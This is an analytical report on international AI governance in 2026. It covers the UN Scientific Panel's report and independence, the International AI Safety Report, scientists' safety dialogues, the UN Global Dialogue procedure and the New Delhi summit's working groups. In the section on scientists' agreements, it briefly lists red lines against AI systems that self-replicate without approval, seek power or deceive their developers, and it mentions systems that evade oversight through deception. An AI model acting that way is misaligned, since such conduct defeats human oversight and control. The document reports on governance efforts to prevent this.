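Governments had made conflicting requests about the panel's recommendations. At the June briefing, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, and asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". China, speaking for itself, hoped the recommendations would be practical. India supported the bloc's statement but urged the panel to avoid "policy prescription", and Switzerland said that drafting political recommendations was not the panel's role.

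Bengio told reporters that the panel would make no recommendations, arguing that doing so would quickly politicise its work and make it harder to stick to the evidence. At the launch on 1 July, according to a United Nations transcript, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. The US government had just restored access to two Anthropic models that it had taken out of use. Bengio repeated that making recommendations was not the panel's job.

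A reporter from the news agency AFP then cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which had spent decades describing the science without, in the reporter's view, getting governments to act. Bengio replied that facts get distorted when they are mixed with preferences. The co-chairs drew a different warning from the IPCC, whose report summaries governments approve line by line. People who had seen that bargaining had advised the AI panel to keep science and policy apart.

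Some evidence suggests that separating scientific assessment from policymaking helps. The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, and they released the text without a recorded dissent. They would probably not have agreed within four months on whether to license frontier models. Ressa argued that the report is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it doesn't prescribe policy.

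The need to agree made the findings more cautious, though. Ressa told the Assembly that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". So members still negotiate over how strongly to word a finding, even when the text leaves out recommendations.

The report also comes closer to giving advice than the co-chairs' answers suggest. On chatbots and children, the panel writes that "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". Elsewhere it calls a UN-based platform for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". Both statements are effectively recommendations, but the panel does not specify which legislature should create the incentives, or by when, so no government has to respond. In practice, the rule seems to restrict the panel from assigning tasks more than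 from expressing opinions.

### Who draws the conclusions

Bengio's defence depends on the Global Dialogue. At the June briefing and the launch, he described it as the political part of the arrangement, where governments would consider the evidence alongside their own values. The European Union and the United Kingdom had asked how the panel would tell governments that a finding clearly warranted action without overstepping its mandate. Bengio answered that scientists can explain how high the stakes are, and that governments should weigh uncertain risks with those stakes in mind.

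The only firm link between the panel and the Dialogue under the resolution is that the panel must present its report, and the Dialogue does not have to respond. The Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary of each meeting. At the second meeting, they must also seek agreement on "common understandings", taking into account earlier summaries and contributions from other stakeholders. The resolution does not mention the panel's report as an input to that task. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) calls the two processes "linked by design" and recommends that the new co-chairs use the panel's work as a guide, which they are free to do.

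For now, the clearest conclusions have come from the Secretary-General, who can put pressure on governments but cannot commit them to anything. At the launch, Guterres drew a single lesson from the report, that governments and people lose influence over AI the longer it advances without shared rules, and urged governments, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He then left the room out of respect for the panel's independence. In Geneva the following week, he proposed four priorities, which IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

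According to Oweke, too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, while complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers. In the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, which gives them a stake in the result. But this process is slow, and the IPCC's assessment cycle lasts six to seven years. A report on AI that took that long would come too late to be useful, so the UN had good reason to exclude governments from the drafting.

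As critics of the non-prescriptive rule point out, nobody has to draw conclusions from the panel's work, but the rule is not the cause. The Assembly could keep the panel from making recommendations and still require governments in the Dialogue to respond to the panel's main findings, even if only to explain why they disagree on them. The Assembly can revisit the arrangement during its 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both bodies.

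Thematic briefs may bring the panel closer to decisions, because a brief can come out while a government is still drafting a law. The panel had begun to publish them by November 2026. It had planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work, and at the June briefing the EU suggested a longer list that included cybersecurity and labour markets. Oweke cautions that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

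### The dispute over independence

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in Tech Policy Press that the report does not establish the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, ask how the panel is independent of states and of industry, and find that the report explains neither. They do not allege that anyone has captured it. Their complaint is that readers have to take its independence on trust. (Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.)

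Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether governments can filter the panel's text. The closest thing to a reply is the UN's earlier FAQ, which states that the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". Nothing in the resolution lets governments amend them. The panel's control over its own agenda is less certain. The members chose their seven themes, but they end the report by offering to take on "new tasks as set by Member States".

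Funding is a weaker point for the panel. In its report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, but doesn't give amounts or conditions. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims, coordinates the panel's secretariat. Tucker and colleagues want pooled funding and a firewall between the secretariat and the science. A partial firewall already exists, because the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University, a separate part of the UN system, on administration.

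Ressa had told the Assembly in June that members disclosed their interests continuously and that the panel strictly limited who could see its documents or attend its meetings. Outsiders cannot check this because the report includes no individual declarations. Disclosure matters because, by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its own confidential but has a standing committee review them. The AI panel could reasonably choose either model. Tucker and colleagues recommend full publication, plus a committee with rules on when members must step aside.

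Tucker and colleagues' most persuasive criticism concerns how the report handles disagreement. The panel describes its job as documenting both consensus and disagreement among scientists, yet the report mostly presents a "broad consensus". Tucker and colleagues slightly overstate the panel's disclaimer, quoting it as saying that no member endorses every point, when the panel wrote that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". But Ressa's description of building towards the centre supports their criticism. A member can accept a sentence as the best available compromise and still think it too weak, and the sign-off procedure would not record that. Governments would find it useful to know which findings nearly failed to win agreement and why.

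Tucker and colleagues also point out that the panel warns against relying on developers' own tests but bases many of its claims about what AI can do on evidence from developers or groups close to them. The panel may have had little choice, since developers have most of the data, but it could still have marked which claims depend on that evidence.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs an older assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The UK commissioned him to lead it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. An interim version appeared in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, before the Paris summit. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* describes the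 report as inspired by the IPCC. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit.

| | UN Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | The General Assembly, by resolution | Governments at Bletchley; the UK commissioned the chair |
| Who writes it | 40 members appointed by the Assembly | The chair and a team of writers, with over 100 experts contributing to the 2026 edition |
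| How governments comment | In Assembly briefings, up to twice a year | Through nominees on an Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the chair |
| Who has the last word | The panel's members | The chair and the independent experts |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| Who must respond | Nobody | Nobody |

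The assessments differ mainly in how governments take part. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each named one member of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. These nominees could raise objections with the chair but could not block a finding, because the experts had full discretion over the content. Governments were therefore more involved than they are with the UN panel, but had less control than under the IPCC's line-by-line approval. Advising gives officials a reason to engage with the argument early, but it does not bind their governments to the text.

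The 2026 edition is narrower than the UN panel's report and concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out much of what developing countries wanted from the UN panel, such as how to share AI's benefits, so it can cover the technical evidence on testing and safeguards in more depth. Bengio's team also issued two shorter updates in late 2025 because a yearly report was falling behind the technology. The UN panel's thematic briefs are meant to solve the same problem.

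The safety report has clearly influenced the UN panel's report, which cites the 2026 edition for the evidence dilemma, the warning that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and the judgement that governance instruments are fragmented. This influence is easy to explain, since the same person chairs one and co-chairs the other, but it also means that the two are not fully independent checks on each other. In June the UK asked how the UN panel would avoid duplicating the safety report, and the best answer is probably that they differ in scope.

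### Agreements among scientists outside government

Scientists who hold no mandate from governments can recommend whatever they like. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, mainly of Chinese and Western researchers, that began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines for AI systems, which included copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving their developers. In Venice that September, they called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to provide evidence that a system is safe before deploying it.

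The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities has ties to government, since Singapore hosted the April 2025 meeting that produced it. The participants published the text in May. It builds on the International AI Safety Report and sorts research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. The Singapore Consensus argues that even rivals have an interest in sharing some of this research. The participants agreed on research priorities, which is easier than agreeing on what governments should prohibit.

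It is difficult to show that either effort has shaped an official text. The best candidate is the ministers' statement from Seoul in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting. Its warning about systems that evade human oversight through deception or replicate without permission closely resembles the Beijing list. But the ministers did not cite the Beijing statement, and the interim International AI Safety Report, published the same month, discussed similar dangers. Guterres's call in Geneva for red lines is no easier to trace, since many campaigners use the phrase. The UN panel's list of places where developers, governments and scientists already meet included the summits, the standards bodies and an industry forum, but not the International Dialogues or the Singapore conference.

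Bengio took part in the International Dialogues and the Singapore Consensus and led the two official assessments, so ideas may well pass between them through people like him, without a citation. Still, the scientists in Beijing and Venice made the kind of specific demands that reporters wanted from the UN panel, and no government had to respond to those either.

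## How the UN Global Dialogue turns consultation into agreed political text

The UN's Scientific Panel supplies evidence about AI, and governments discuss what to do about it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where governments stated their positions without negotiating a text. Governments have a harder task at the second meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, where they are meant to find points of agreement.

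### The procedure in resolution 79/325

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), limits the Dialogue to one meeting a year of up to two days. The meeting is held alongside another UN event and alternates between Geneva and New York. It has to fit in speeches by ministers, a plenary open to companies and civil society, the presentation of the panel's annual report, and thematic discussions.

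The president of the General Assembly appoints two new co-chairs for each meeting, one of whom must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. The co-chairs choose the main topics and can draw on seven subjects listed in the resolution: safe and trustworthy AI; gaps in countries' capacity; AI's social and economic implications; how well different countries' rules work together; human rights; transparency and human oversight; and open-source software, data and models. After the meeting, they write a co-chairs' summary on their own authority, without governments negotiating it line by line.

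Under paragraph 8, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" on the priority areas for international AI governance. These common understandings feed into the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, which the NYU Center on International Cooperation says will take place in September 2027. Paragraph 8 sets no earlier deadline, so the co-chairs could keep consulting for about four months after the New York Dialogue. The resolution doesn't specify what happens if governments fail to agree.

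The Assembly may also decide at the review whether the Dialogue and the panel should continue. Participants in a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more.

### How the drafts changed

Governments negotiated the resolution through the summer of 2025 and twice changed what they expected the Dialogue to produce. The table compares the second and fourth revisions of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, from June and July, with the resolution the Assembly adopted in August.

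| | Second revision | Fourth revision | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A "substantive chapter on AI governance" in the Compact review | A declaration reflecting common understandings | Common understandings, in no particular form |
| Method | Not specified | "Intergovernmental negotiations" | "Intergovernmental consultations" |
| Who runs it | Not specified | The co-facilitators of the Compact review | The co-chairs of the second Dialogue |
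| Role of companies, researchers and civil society | Not specified | They may endorse the declaration | The co-chairs take their contributions into account |

The July draft, the most ambitious of the three, would have produced a named document, and companies that endorsed it would have made a public commitment. The final wording still requires governments to agree, but they don't have to call the process a negotiation or the result a declaration. That probably made the text more acceptable to governments wary of UN rules on AI.

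The Dialogue's co-chairs know the discussions best, but choosing them to run the consultations also has a drawback. They must hand their result to whoever runs the Compact review, and the resolution does not require that person or group to use it.

Developing countries secured more in the July draft than in the June draft. The June entry on capacity said only "capacity gaps". The July entry covered access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing, and negotiators had also added open-source software and models to the list of subjects.

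### What governments and others asked for

The first co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, took up their posts on 31 October 2025. They ran six months of consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues, while most other groups put safety first.

The consultation form, visible in the reply from the OECD (2026), asked respondents to choose up to four of the resolution's seven subjects as priorities for urgent action. A government could therefore choose both capacity-building and safety, so the split is better read as a difference in order of priority than as a conflict. It arises because most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, and many lack the computing power and trained staff to use AI well, let alone test it.

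Respondents also disagreed about what the Dialogue was for. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for industry to take part "on equal footing with governments" and for the Dialogue to complement existing work. The Global South Alliance (GSA, 2026), a civil society coalition, wanted it to find ways to pay for capacity-building, track the money and draw up a roadmap for national programmes. A two-day meeting can give industry an equal chance to speak, but the GSA's requests need a budget and an organisation to manage it.

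López and Tammsaar could choose topics but mainly used that power to avoid leaving any out. They grouped all seven subjects into four clusters, which the United Nations matched to the paragraphs of the resolution. The clusters were AI's opportunities and implications; AI divides, with open-source models; safe AI, with the compatibility of national rules; and human rights, with transparency and human oversight. The NYU Center credits such choices with keeping all member states on board. But a respondent who had argued for one subject over another could reasonably wonder what difference the submission had made. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants at a gathering in Geneva just after the Dialogue asked for more openness about how the co-chairs shape the agenda and use the input they receive.

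### Two days in Geneva

The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists delegations from 163 countries. Other attendance figures vary with what people counted. At the closing session, Tammsaar reported more than 4,200 registered participants. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from the civil society project CADE, puts participation at more than 3,000, including over 60 ministers.

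The timetable left little room for debate. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the panel had one hour on the first morning to present its report, followed by three hours of statements by governments and others. Two of the four thematic sessions then ran at the same time, so a delegation with a single AI expert had to choose between the session on capacity-building and the one on AI's wider implications. Government statements resumed the next afternoon. López closed the meeting with the hope that there would be more time in future to hear all the speakers.

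One piece of technical work did reach the Dialogue with a clear mandate. In December 2025 the General Assembly asked a working group of UN agencies to map the UN's AI capacity-building programmes, look for gaps and report to the Dialogue. The officials who presented the results counted 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, according to a session transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Only 87 initiatives involved more than one body. The officials also found far more tools and research papers than training courses.

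The mapping does well on three of the four questions because the Assembly ordered it, a named group wrote it, and it was due at a particular meeting. It does poorly on the fourth because nobody was required to respond to it. Acting on the finding that UN agencies mostly work alone would require deciding which of them should combine their programmes, and the Dialogue has no means of making that decision.

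Tammsaar described the general problem similarly, telling delegates that the world lacked "practical mechanisms" more than it lacked principles. He relayed a challenge raised in the discussions, which was to arrive in New York with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments".

Governments adopted nothing in Geneva, so others were free to describe the outcome as they liked. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) that the Dialogue itself had called for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of global governance. Many speakers had asked for something similar, but no government had agreed to that wording.

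### The September summary

López and Tammsaar released their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office, they saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

- AI can help development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so they need investment and cooperation.
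- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring existing efforts together.

Capacity, the governments' first priority, appears in the first two areas. None of the four areas covers testing frontier models or setting risk thresholds, although safety was the first priority of most other groups. Tammsaar reported that the session on safe AI had discussed a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards, but the co-chairs probably did not hear enough governments agree on these to call it convergence.

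Human rights is a less settled area than its place on the list suggests. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compares the statements submitted in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither Japan nor Türkiye mentioned human rights.

However, an omission from a joint statement is weak evidence of opposition. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 and China at a UN briefing only a month earlier, so at least one of the bloc's members wanted the language that the bloc left out. A joint statement contains only what every member will accept, and the common understandings will face the same constraint in a much larger group.

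The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which is most of what a technical drafter would need to know before starting work. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, five civil society coalitions had made a more specific request that would at least have named a body to do the work. They wanted the thematic summary to reaffirm the mandate of the UN human rights office and strengthen its capacity to advise on digital matters.

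### The United States, the EU and China

The United States allowed the resolution to pass by consensus in 2025 but sent only a working-level delegation to Geneva. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Ten days earlier, the US government had hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its own supply-chain initiative, where the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI. The US government is therefore willing to agree to political texts on AI, but it prefers forums where it chooses the partners and the subject.

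For the EU, Roberto Viola of the European Commission argued that governments need credible, independent scientific evidence and warned them against a race to the bottom. Because the EU already has a detailed AI law, a global text would add little to the duties of companies operating in Europe, but it could discourage other countries from attracting those companies with weaker rules.

China supports the UN process and is also building an alternative. In September 2025 its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council, "We support the U.N. playing a central role in AI governance", as quoted in PJ Media's *The UN Wants to Control Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025). Two months earlier, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026, less than two weeks after the Geneva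 meeting closed. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation and plan to headquarter it in Shanghai.

Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised noted that the new organisation had few high-level signatories, no Western members and few African ones. They saw more optics than clear commitments. They thought Chinese companies had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open-source models than Chinese diplomats had with their promises.

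That assessment came within days of the signing, and the organisation could still grow into its role. Most governments told the UN that capacity building is their first priority. The Dialogue has no programmes to offer them, but an organisation with a headquarters and staff might. It could then write the terms on which countries share computing power or training. The same participants worried that the Chinese organisation and Pax Silica would together push other countries to take sides.

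### Before the New York meeting

On 16 October 2026, the president of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea to co-chair the second Dialogue. This gave them 199 days before it opened, seven weeks less than López and Tammsaar had for the first. They must reach an agreement as well as organise a meeting.

According to the NYU Center, they have to settle their timetable, the themes, how consultations will work and what the consultations will produce. The choice of what to produce affects all the other decisions. Governments could quickly agree on a list of headings such as "capacity-building" and "child safety", but it would commit nobody to anything. A text with definitions would be more useful, but governments would have to start on it almost at once.

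The panel has to present its next report at the Dialogue, and the 2026 report came out only days before that year's Dialogue. If the new co-chairs wait for the next report, they will have almost no time left to prepare. If they don't wait, governments will choose their priorities before seeing the evidence. The panel could help by publishing its chapters or more of its thematic briefs early in 2027 so that the co-chairs can schedule consultations around them, and nothing in the resolution prevents this.

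EJIL: Talk!'s analysis identifies universal access to AI technology, together with the ability to govern it, as the most likely common ground. Access came up repeatedly in the Geneva statements, and it fits the UN's existing development work. Child protection is another good candidate, since the G7 leaders adopted a declaration on it in June 2026 and Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge in Geneva. An agreed definition of an AI incident would be narrower and more technical. Bengio asked for one at a Security Council meeting in September, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

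Whatever its subject, a common understanding will help technical drafters only if it assigns someone a task. A statement that children need protection from AI-related harms would repeat what governments have already told each other. If governments also asked a particular UN agency to propose a way of classifying those harms in time for the Compact review, the work would have an author, a deadline and a body to receive it. Paragraph 8 limits the common understandings to priority areas, but it does not stop governments from attaching requests to them.

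### A short text with six annexes

The most detailed proposal for turning the Dialogue into a drafting process predates the Geneva meeting. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a paper from the NYU Center (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), recommended a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" consisting of a short political text and six technical annexes. The political text would contain commitments on managing AI's risks, distributing its rewards and aligning national rules. The annexes would supply the details as non-binding frameworks.

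| Annex | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI evaluation | Common tests, shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure |
| Information integrity | A declaration on labelling AI content, elections and platforms' duties |
| Access to infrastructure | Regional hubs, shared computing, multilingual data and a voluntary fund |
| Public-sector AI | Minimum standards for how governments buy, audit and oversee AI |
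| Compatibility of rules | Minimum documentation and templates for recognising each other's procedures |
| Institutions | A map of existing bodies and three models for coordinating them |

The work would take 24 months. In the first six months, governments would consult, map existing initiatives and endorse the six headings. Over the next year, experts and stakeholders would develop the content at thematic roundtables. In the last six months, governments would turn a first draft into a negotiated text and submit it to the General Assembly.

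The design has the usual advantage of separating the two kinds of text, so experts could revise an annex without reopening the political agreement. But it fits poorly with what the resolution provides.

Time is the most obvious constraint. Camelli and de Mooij do not specify when the 24 months begin. If the period began when the first co-chairs took office, month 18 would end in the last days of April 2027, just before the New York meeting. Month 24 would end in October, after the Compact review is due. Governments would have about four months to negotiate seven documents. Governments are also behind schedule, because the co-chairs' four areas of convergence do not include the six headings that governments were meant to endorse first.

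Money is just as tight. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Dialogue "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. Camelli and de Mooij acknowledge that the UN allocated no new regular budget and propose only a light secretariat, with virtual consultations and regional workshops. López and Tammsaar relied on staff from two UN agencies and their own small diplomatic missions. Borrowed staff can organise consultations, but writing a test for a frontier model requires people who can run such tests, and most of them work for AI companies or a few national institutes.

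The mandate is a harder problem. Negotiators removed the words "negotiations" and "declaration" from the resolution in 2025, and the roadmap would bring both back, even though Camelli and de Mooij themselves call the Dialogue a "non-negotiating format". The annex on evaluation also depends on the Scientific Panel to define testing protocols and recommend benchmarks, but the Assembly limited the panel to reviewing existing research and told it not to prescribe policy.

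A smaller version is still possible. The Assembly can widen the mandate at the Compact review, and governments could use the common understandings to choose one or two annexes to start with. The paper on institutions would be the easiest, because its proposed author is the Secretary-General, whose staff could probably write it within existing resources, as UN agencies did with their map of capacity-building. The annex on evaluation would be the most valuable for safety but the hardest to write in a forum of 193 countries.

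### Connecting frameworks that already exist

Governments could also use the Dialogue to connect existing frameworks without drafting new ones. They could follow the "anchors and hooks" model from Partnership on AI's toolkit, in which some texts give others their context. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April 2026 discussion of the model at the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of meetings for officials and researchers.

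Participants cited the Hiroshima reporting form as an anchor because other risk-management texts can build on it. They saw the OECD's AI principles and its definition of AI as among the closest things to a universal anchor. They also warned against "anchor inflation", because a text loses its organising power if too many others have the same status.

The common understandings could be a strong basis for other frameworks, since all UN members would have taken part in agreeing on them. The OECD, standards bodies and national regulators could then show how their own frameworks carry them out, and the UN would not need to write any tests. But this works only if the common understandings are specific enough to rule some frameworks out, because almost any framework could claim to build on a statement that AI should benefit everyone.

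One participant said in April that technical systems can be interoperable, meaning that they exchange and use the same information, while laws can at most be compatible. Treating the two alike makes a contested policy choice look like a technical necessity. The distinction would help the co-chairs because governments could agree on a common format for reporting AI incidents without agreeing on what a regulator must do after receiving a report.

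### Free discussion and drafting elsewhere

Camelli and de Mooij give the best argument for a meeting that produces no negotiated text. When officials aren't negotiating wording, they can ask questions, admit doubts and find out where agreement is possible. Small delegations can take part without a team of lawyers, and major powers have less reason to stay away or obstruct. The General Assembly seems to have wanted this kind of meeting. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes both new UN bodies as deliberately cautious and designed to survive competition between AI powers. Since then, American, Chinese, Russian and European officials have used the UN to set out their views on AI.

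Universal attendance is also valuable in itself. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, the point for many of the countries that pushed for the Dialogue is legitimacy, because the UN is the only place where every country can help to shape global rules. Some participants in the July discussion saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to influence AI governance.

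But the first meeting made limited use of this freedom. Camelli and de Mooij had warned against filling it with scripted national statements, but these still took up a good part of the programme. Others in the July discussion found the exchanges abstract. Officials may speak more candidly in small sessions than in a televised plenary, so the format probably matters as much as the absence of negotiation.

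The more serious objection is that others write the rules in the meantime. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Global governance of AI* notes that the two new UN bodies are mainly consultative and cannot set binding rules for governments or industry. Drafting continues in groups where fewer countries are represented. In Geneva, during the same week as the Dialogue, a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool tests for AI models, and a workshop at the AI for Good summit continued a UN telecommunications agency's work on benchmarks. That summer, European standards bodies approved their first standard in support of the EU's AI law. A country that participates fully in the Dialogue may have no say in these groups, yet its companies may still have to meet the standards they write.

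Giving the drafting to all 193 members would not solve this. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. A threshold that every government could accept might well be too weak to constrain any developer. In Geneva, López answered that the Dialogue should connect existing efforts, not replace them. One participant in the July discussion compared the UN's most plausible role to conducting an orchestra.

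The co-chairs have no authority over the OECD, the standards bodies or the companies. Governments have some, because they sit on the OECD's committees, fund national testing institutes and send delegates to standards meetings. If governments agree in 2027 on what they want from those bodies, their officials can take the request there, and developing countries will have helped to write it. The July participants doubted that the UN would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents involving models that anyone can download.

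## Working groups that report to a summit: New Delhi 2026

The AI Impact Summit took place in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, less than five months before the UN's first Global Dialogue. It was the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park, and the first in the global South. India set up seven working groups to prepare for it, and the leaders' declaration mentions work from all seven. But most of the groups' products get a single sentence, and officials had settled the wording before the summit opened.

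### The seven groups

The organisers built the programme around three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven subjects, called chakras, each with a working group. NeGD's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Mumbai* (2026), a notice from an Indian government agency, describes the groups as bringing together governments, international organisations and experts to "explore insights and policy ideas". According to PIB, the Indian government's press office, each group was to turn the three themes into concrete areas of action.

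IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group* gives the most detailed account of how a group worked. Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, chaired the group with the Netherlands and Indonesia. It met in Lucknow on 12 January 2026, in person and online, and the public could submit suggestions of up to 2,000 characters. Members were to promote cooperation, share knowledge and find ways to expand AI projects that already worked, but they did not have to produce any particular document, and leaders did not have to respond to one.

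The group on safe and trusted AI met behind closed doors in Chennai on 11 December 2025, according to Digital India's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave*. The human capital group met in Guwahati on 5 and 6 January 2026 under T. G. Sitharam, an Indian professor. Digital India (2026) describes the meeting as advancing "national deliberations" on education and jobs, so the group was apparently working on Indian policy as well as an international text. Other working group meetings followed in Mumbai, Hyderabad and, on 20 January, Bengaluru.

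The table below lists what the groups delivered. The wording in the right column comes from the declaration as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

| Working group | Products in the declaration | What the governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note of" |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | "take note of" |
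| Safe and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note | "recognize the development of" |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note of" |
| Inclusion | An unnamed platform for sharing knowledge | "take note of the development of" |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling; a playbook on workforce development | "take note of" |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles; a playbook on infrastructure | "recognize that" the principles "would guide us"; "take note of" the playbook |

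### Two timelines

The declaration was almost finished while the groups' products were still waiting for their public launch.

| Date | Declaration | Working groups |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December to 20 January | Drafting under way by an unknown date | Groups meet in Indian cities |
| 10 February | EU governments receive a revised text | The text already mentions every product in the table above |
| 13 February | EU governments receive the text that the European Commission is to endorse | |
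| 18 February | | The summit's third day opens with the groups' products |
| 21 February | India announces the declaration, with 88 endorsers | |

The leaders in New Delhi received a finished text. The version of 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), lacks the list of signatories but otherwise differs from the published version only in small corrections, such as "fostering" for "foster". Three days later the Council sent the same text to member governments as the second step of its procedure for non-binding instruments. Any substantive change after that would probably have had to go back to those governments.

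The public had to wait longer for the declaration, and TIME reported as the summit closed that few details were available. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected at least 70 signatories and promised to release their names and the text on the Saturday. The wording had not changed for more than a week, so the delay was probably about who would sign.

The design looks sequential because the working groups met before the declaration came out. According to South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), the summit's products build on the groups' recommendations. The declaration has one section for each group, so the groups clearly shaped its structure.

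The working groups contributed very little to the text beyond their products' titles and brief descriptions. Each section begins with general statements about its subject and then mentions the products, usually in one sentence. The drafters did not take a definition, test, target or method from any group. The groups could have supplied the titles and descriptions before finishing the documents. The text of 10 February was itself a revision, so drafting may have begun while the groups were still meeting. In substance, New Delhi was closer to a parallel design in which the text referred to the groups' products.

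The best evidence of influence is in the other direction, from the negotiation to the working groups' products. The group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the advisory firm DGA Group, reports that negotiators renamed it the Trusted AI Commons. The declaration also replaces "safe and trusted AI" with "secure and trusted AI" and "inclusion" with "access", and it never uses the words "safety" or "inclusion". This may be why it leaves the inclusion group's platform unnamed, since IndiaAI's list of *Key Outcomes* includes an Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI. DGA Group attributes the softer wording to external pressure but does not name the governments behind it.

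### What "take note" means for each product

In the declaration, the governments take note of seven products and recognize three, but do not adopt, endorse or welcome any of them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in under a thousand words. Signatories do not have to use, pay for or report on any product, and the declaration does not assign the products to a secretariat or set a date for reviewing them.

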